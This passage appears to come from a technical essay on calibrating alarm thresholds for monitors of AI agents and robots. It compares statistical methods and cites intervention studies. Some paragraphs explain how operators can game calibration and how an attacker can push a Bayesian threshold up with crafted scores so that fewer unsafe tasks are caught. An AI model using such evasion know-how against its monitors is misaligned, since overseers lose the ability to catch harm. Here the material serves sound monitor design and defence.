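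The main drawback is that the monitor protects nobody during a silent run. The operator also has to decide when someone should read the log. If nobody reads it until the end, a person may be harmed after a silent alarm that could have prevented it. If someone reads it daily and steps in, the run is no longer silent, and the operator can't always tell what would have happened without the intervention.

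Operators learn much more about false alarms than about misses from silent runs. When one task in 1,000 is unsafe, a run of 300 tasks has only a 26% chance of including an unsafe one. Someone also has to label the tasks, because without labels the operator learns how often the monitor would sound but not how often it would be right.

An operator who doesn't want alarms can keep extending the silent run while telling customers that a monitor is in place. The operator can also choose a quiet month for the run, or raise the threshold until the log looks good and then report the false-alarm rate from that same log. Setting a fixed end date and checking the chosen threshold in a second silent period would prevent most of this.

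### Provisional values with an expiry date

Sometimes a system has to run now with a working alarm, and the best available threshold is a guess. The operator can then mark the value as provisional and state when it lapses. ARC-2's provisional rule applies until calibration data are available. A fixed expiry date would give people a reason to collect those data, which this open-ended condition does not.

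The expiry date should depend on how fast evidence arrives. If reviewers can confirm 20 safe tasks a week and the operator wants to support a false-alarm budget of 1%, the required 299 tasks take 15 weeks, so an expiry after four months would be reasonable. Some events should also make a threshold expire early. ClinGuard remeasures its baselines whenever the hospital changes the acting model, the policies or the steps of a task, and a provisional threshold could expire at the same times.

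What happens when a provisional threshold expires matters more than the expiry date. If expiry turns off the alarm, the rule has made the system less safe. If the whole system has to stop, the operator will be under great pressure to approve any number that keeps it running. A better default is a restricted mode in which a person approves each risky action until the data support a threshold. This takes staff time, which also gives the operator a good incentive to finish the calibration.

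Expiry dates are commonly abused through routine renewal, and after a few extensions a provisional value is effectively permanent. This would be harder if each renewal required new evidence and a signature from someone outside the team requesting it. If the evidence is still insufficient at renewal, the operator should abstain, as Gao did for the customer-management agents.

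## The three methods applied to one monitor

An operator with enough data no longer has to guess at a threshold, but still has to choose a method. Suppose the example monitor, with safe scores averaging 0 and unsafe scores averaging 3, checks 10,000 tasks a day. Ten of them are unsafe, and missing one is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The operator could use the highest of 300 safe scores, the score that meets a regulator's 1% false-alarm budget, or the score at which an alarm becomes worthwhile under the cost rule. These are the expected results for one day, with costs measured in false alarms:

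| Source of the threshold | Threshold | False alarms | Unsafe tasks caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of 300 safe scores | 2.83 | 23 | 5.7 of 10 | 4,360 |
| 1% budget | 2.33 | 100 | 7.5 of 10 | 2,600 |
| Bayesian | 1.50 | 667 | 9.3 of 10 | 1,335 |
| No monitor | – | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The highest of 300 scores varies from one set to the next, so the first row uses its median. One set in 20 has a highest score above 3.58, and with a threshold that high the monitor would catch fewer than three of the ten unsafe tasks.

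The Bayesian threshold was bound to rank first because the cost rule minimizes expected cost for a given base rate and cost ratio, and this operator has the right values for both.

The worst-observed-case threshold does badly because the size of the record determines its false-alarm rate. Each new safe task has a 1 in 301 chance of scoring higher than all 300 recorded ones, so the 9,990 safe tasks produce 33 false alarms a day on average. The median is 23 because an occasional record with a low maximum raises the average. In an intrusion-detection test in *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), using only part of a day's calibration data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, with the same model and test scores.

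In the example, a longer record makes the result worse. The highest of 3,000 safe scores is typically about 3.50, and a threshold set there catches three of the ten unsafe tasks and costs about 6,900 a day. Gao's rule avoids this by setting the threshold at a lower-ranked score as the record grows.

The 1% budget also looks better here than it would in practice, because setting the threshold at exactly 2.33 requires knowing the distribution of safe scores. An operator who had only 300 safe scores and wanted 95% confidence in the 1% limit would have to set the threshold at the highest one, so the first two rows would be the same. With 10,000 confirmed safe scores, the operator could use the 84th highest, about 2.39, and the cost would fall to about 2,800.

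### A base rate ten times lower

Now suppose only one task in 10,000 is unsafe, but the operator still believes the rate is one in 1,000 and leaves the thresholds unchanged.

| Source of the threshold | False alarms | Average misses per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of 300 safe scores | 23 | 0.43 | 457 |
| 1% budget | 100 | 0.25 | 350 |
| Bayesian | 668 | 0.07 | 735 |
| No monitor | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

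The Bayesian threshold is now the worst of the three. It was low because the operator expected ten unsafe tasks a day, which justified hundreds of false alarms. There is now only one unsafe task to catch, but the number of false alarms has hardly changed. The other two thresholds didn't depend on the base rate, so a wrong estimate of it didn't affect them.

With the correct base rate, the Bayesian threshold would be 2.27 and the cost 349. The cost under the 1% budget is within about one false alarm of that, but only by luck. The Bayesian threshold of 1.50 costs less than the budget when there are more than about three unsafe tasks a day, so the operator could overestimate the base rate threefold and still do better with that threshold. If the operator overestimated the base rate 20-fold, the same threshold would cost about 700 a day, compared with 500 with no monitor.

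Misjudging the costs has the same effect. The cost rule depends only on the base-rate odds multiplied by the cost ratio, so an operator who thinks a miss is ten times worse than it is gets the same wrong threshold as one who thinks unsafe tasks are ten times more common than they are. But experience will correct only the base rate, because reviewing alarms can't show how bad a miss is. If people review every alarm, an operator who overestimated the base rate expects about nine real ones a day at the threshold of 1.50 and finds about one, so the mistake should be obvious within days.

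All three methods benefit from the example's known distributions. The 300 recorded tasks were all safe, the 1% threshold does flag 1%, and the Bayesian operator knows how unsafe tasks score, which few real operators do. If unsafe scores averaged 2 instead of 3, the daily costs at the original base rate would rise to about 8,000 for the record-based threshold, 6,380 for the budget-based threshold and 3,750 for the Bayesian threshold. The false-alarm rates would stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

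### Misjudging the odds by a factor of 20

A building's sprinkler system has the same problem. It starts when a smoke reading passes a threshold. An unchecked fire costs D and running the sprinklers costs T, so a correct alarm saves D − T and a false one wastes T. If P is the probability of a fire, the cost rule puts the threshold at the reading where

(frequency of the reading in a fire)/(frequency without a fire) = (1 − P)/P × T/(D − T).

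An owner who thinks fires are 20 times rarer than they are will require a ratio 20 times too high. If the readings follow the same distributions as the example monitor's scores, this raises the threshold by (ln 20)/3, or about 1.0. Overestimating the frequency of fires by a factor of 20 lowers the threshold by the same amount.

The table shows the extra cost of each mistake over 10,000 readings, ten of them from fires. All amounts are in sprinkler runs.

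| What a correct alarm saves | Extra cost if the odds are 20 times too low | Extra cost if the odds are 20 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9,700 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 50 | 130 | 480 |

Underestimating the danger of a rare catastrophe is much worse than overestimating it only if the catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh its rarity. The usual argument for erring on the side of caution rests on this condition. If a fire does only about 50 times as much damage as a sprinkler run, the owner who overestimates the danger loses more. The two mistakes are equally bad when the expected loss from underestimating, P × (D − T), equals the expected loss from overestimating, (1 − P) × T, which is almost exactly the case for the example monitor.

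### When acting on an alarm helps

So far we have assumed that every correct alarm prevents the harm. *RESCUE*, from October 2026, tests whether this is true for robots. The researchers ran two robot-control models on simulated tasks for a total of 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed. Every eight or ten steps, they saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings. They restarted runs from these states 128,340 times. In some restarts the robot carried on, and in others it first performed a fixed recovery routine, such as releasing an object and backing away. Comparing the outcomes showed what an alarm at each moment could have achieved. The researchers calculated the value of a third response, stopping and starting again, from the lengths of the runs.

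On the main set of tasks, the first model failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of these had a saved moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding by carrying on. Allowing the recovery routine as well raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response would have given the robot an even chance from any saved moment.

Stopping a hopeless attempt early could still save time, but not much. On average, the alarm left 87 of the 220 steps unused, which the researchers estimated was equivalent to 0.09 resets. A false alarm lost the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again and might then fail. One needless stop therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones, and successful runs outnumbered failures six to one. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save time overall only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of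 2.0% to 3.3%.

The researchers tested four families of monitor, and on the main conditions none showed a lower cost than never intervening. Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but cost relative to never intervening favoured them in none of 15.

They also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost on validation data. For five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the resulting threshold was so high that no alarm sounded in testing. This resembles abstention, but it happened because the alarms didn't appear worth acting on, given the data, rather than because there was too little data.

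The cost rule can account for this if C_miss is replaced by the loss that an alarm actually prevents. For the first robot, with 87 steps left, stopping is then worthwhile only if failure is more than 93% likely. If the example monitor's alarms prevented only a tenth of the harm, its threshold should rise from 1.50 to 2.27, as it would if the base rate were ten times lower. If they prevented only a twentieth, a monitor with a threshold of 1.50 would be worse than no monitor.

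Language-model agents have a similar problem. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) calculates when intervening pays. If it rescues a share r of runs that would have failed and ruins a share d of runs that would have succeeded, it helps only when the failure rate exceeds

d/(r + d).

On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so more than 82% of runs would have to be heading for failure for intervening to help overall. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark where the agents succeeded 57% to 70% of the time without intervention, intervening consistently failed to help and often made results worse.

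The response can also have no effect. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot tests, the warning on its own left the user's estimated trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 steps where that trust was too high. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap all six times, but the testbed's policy for excessive trust was to explain the answer instead. (An observer chose when to intervene, so the comparison isn't a controlled one.)

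Other results are more encouraging. *RoboRecover* (2026), another robot benchmark, tested two responses: returning to an earlier state and applying a short learned correction. Their success rates rose to 77.0% and 75.5% when a monitor decided when to use them. In three of six *RESCUE* tests with deliberately weakened robots, one monitor had a lower cost than never intervening, and the reduction was largest where 34% of runs failed.

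*RESCUE* is also a hard test for monitors, because every failure was a robot running out of time, with no damage or injuries. Suppose each failure on the first model also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent it. By the paper's formula, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the monitor's rate of 7.25% would be acceptable. The results are therefore strong evidence against stopping robots merely to save time, but much weaker evidence against monitors meant to prevent severe harm.

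To find out whether acting on alarms helps, an operator needs to compare it with doing nothing. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) found that about two-thirds of one robot corrector's apparent rescues would have happened anyway. Before using any correction, it recommends running a few hundred pairs of episodes, each comparing the correction with a placebo in the same scene. That is practical in a simulator, but an operator can't repeat a real conversation with a suicidal user to see what would have happened without the alarm.

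### The eight cases

The methods in the eight cases relied on different data and assumptions, and each had problems in testing or use.

| Case | Source of the number | Data needed | What was assumed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agents (Gao) | Highest safe scores | 59 safe units for 5% at 95% confidence | New tasks resemble recorded ones, all truly safe | A 10% budget produced up to 20% false alarms |
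| Drift monitors | Curve fitted to the top scores | About 1,000 scores to start, many more to extrapolate | The tail follows the curve and doesn't change | A 0.1% target produced 1.21% on one data set |
| Language-model output (Schirmer and colleagues) | Budget chosen by the user | 19 safe sequences for 5% on average, 59 at 95% confidence | Calibration and deployment data match | Detection stayed below 80% on red-team conversations |
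| Operating regimes | Posterior and costs | Priors, costs and a score distribution for each regime | The true regime is on the list | A market filter overestimated Crisis, 55% against 33% |
| Bound on harm (Bengio and colleagues) | Cautious posterior and a chosen limit | A prior for every hypothesis | The true hypothesis is on the list | The most cautious setting rejected almost everything |
| Following distance | Physics with measured or official braking values | Brake tests and records of hard braking | The car ahead never brakes harder than the set value | An official model driver crashed in 3 of 38 cases that real drivers survived |
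| Chinese chatbot rules | Decision by an authority | 300 test questions of each kind | Test questions resemble real use | The successor dropped the fixed run-time limits within two years |
| Trust in a chatbot (Ding and colleagues) | Judgement after piloting | A pilot | A gap means the same in every task | The alarm was on for 103 of 144 steps |

In most of these failures, the calculation was sound for the data or list the operator had, but that data or list did not match reality. Gao also points out that the agent study did not measure the benefit of intervening, so a threshold that passed all of the study's tests might still not have been worth acting on.

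### Combining the methods

The three methods answer different questions, so an operator can use them together:

1. An authority sets the false-alarm budget, the confidence it requires and the response to an alarm. It first checks that the budget is below the break-even rate for that response.
2. The operator collects confirmed safe tasks from each operating regime and finds a cut-off for each with Gao's rule.
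3. While the system runs, a posterior over the regimes moves the threshold between these cut-offs.
4. If a regime has too few safe tasks, or recent scores fit none of the regimes, the operator abstains. The system then continues only in a restricted mode, with a person approving each risky action.

The calibration has to use the same unit as the budget. *ConfGuard* missed its target for false alarms when calibrated on separate windows of machine readings, but met it when calibrated on whole histories.

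Two 2026 papers combine some of these steps. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) calculates the posterior probability that a process is in its normal regime and derives a threshold from the costs of the two errors. It then uses simulation to adjust that threshold to produce a chosen rate of false signals. The model of normal behaviour stays fixed while the monitor runs, so an attacker can't gradually change it, as they could with SPOT.

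*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does something similar for drift in the traffic that a safety classifier handles. In each of two regimes, the monitor counts how often scores fall below two fixed levels, and it raises an alarm when either count grows unusually fast. The researchers choose all four alarm thresholds together under one false-alarm allowance. Because they can only estimate the normal rates, they draw possible rates from a posterior and test the thresholds on replayed traffic. They accept the thresholds if at most 30% of the draws produce a false alarm in any of ten replays. They chose the 30% limit for its effect on detection, so no authority had decided how many false alarms were tolerable. They also tested for false alarms on a stream they had used in development.

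Suppose an authority limits the example monitor's false-alarm rate to 1% under each of two conditions, normal and heavy load. Heavy load raises the average safe score from 0 to 1. The operator would need 299 safe tasks to have 95% confidence of meeting the limit in one condition, and 368 from each condition to have 95% confidence of meeting both limits together. An operator with enough data to set the thresholds exactly would use 2.33 for normal load and 3.33 for heavy load. The threshold that keeps the expected false-alarm rate at 1% is 2.59 if the posterior gives heavy load a 10% probability, and 3.08 if it gives 50%.

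This satisfies the authority, but under heavy load the monitor catches only 37% of unsafe tasks. If ten in 10,000 tasks are unsafe, the daily cost is about 6,380. The cost rule would set the threshold at 2.0, which lowers the daily cost to about 3,170 but gives a false-alarm rate of 16%. The posterior can't resolve this conflict. Under heavy load, the authority must accept either more false alarms or a monitor that misses most unsafe tasks.

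As with the purely Bayesian threshold, an attacker can raise this one without setting off an alarm. After a long normal period, the threshold is 2.47. Three tasks that each score 2 then increase the probability of heavy load from 5% to 81% and the threshold to 3.25, which reduces the detection rate from 70% to 40%. The operator could let the threshold fall automatically with the posterior but require a review before raising it above 2.33. The false-alarm rate would then be about 9% under heavy load until a reviewer approved a higher threshold.

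An operator with too few safe tasks from heavy load may be tempted to avoid abstaining by merging the two regimes and calibrating on all the tasks together. If a tenth of the traffic is heavy, the merged threshold is 2.59 and the overall false-alarm rate exactly meets the 1% budget, but the rate under heavy load is 5.6%. The authority could prevent this by setting the list of regimes itself and requiring a count of safe tasks for each one.
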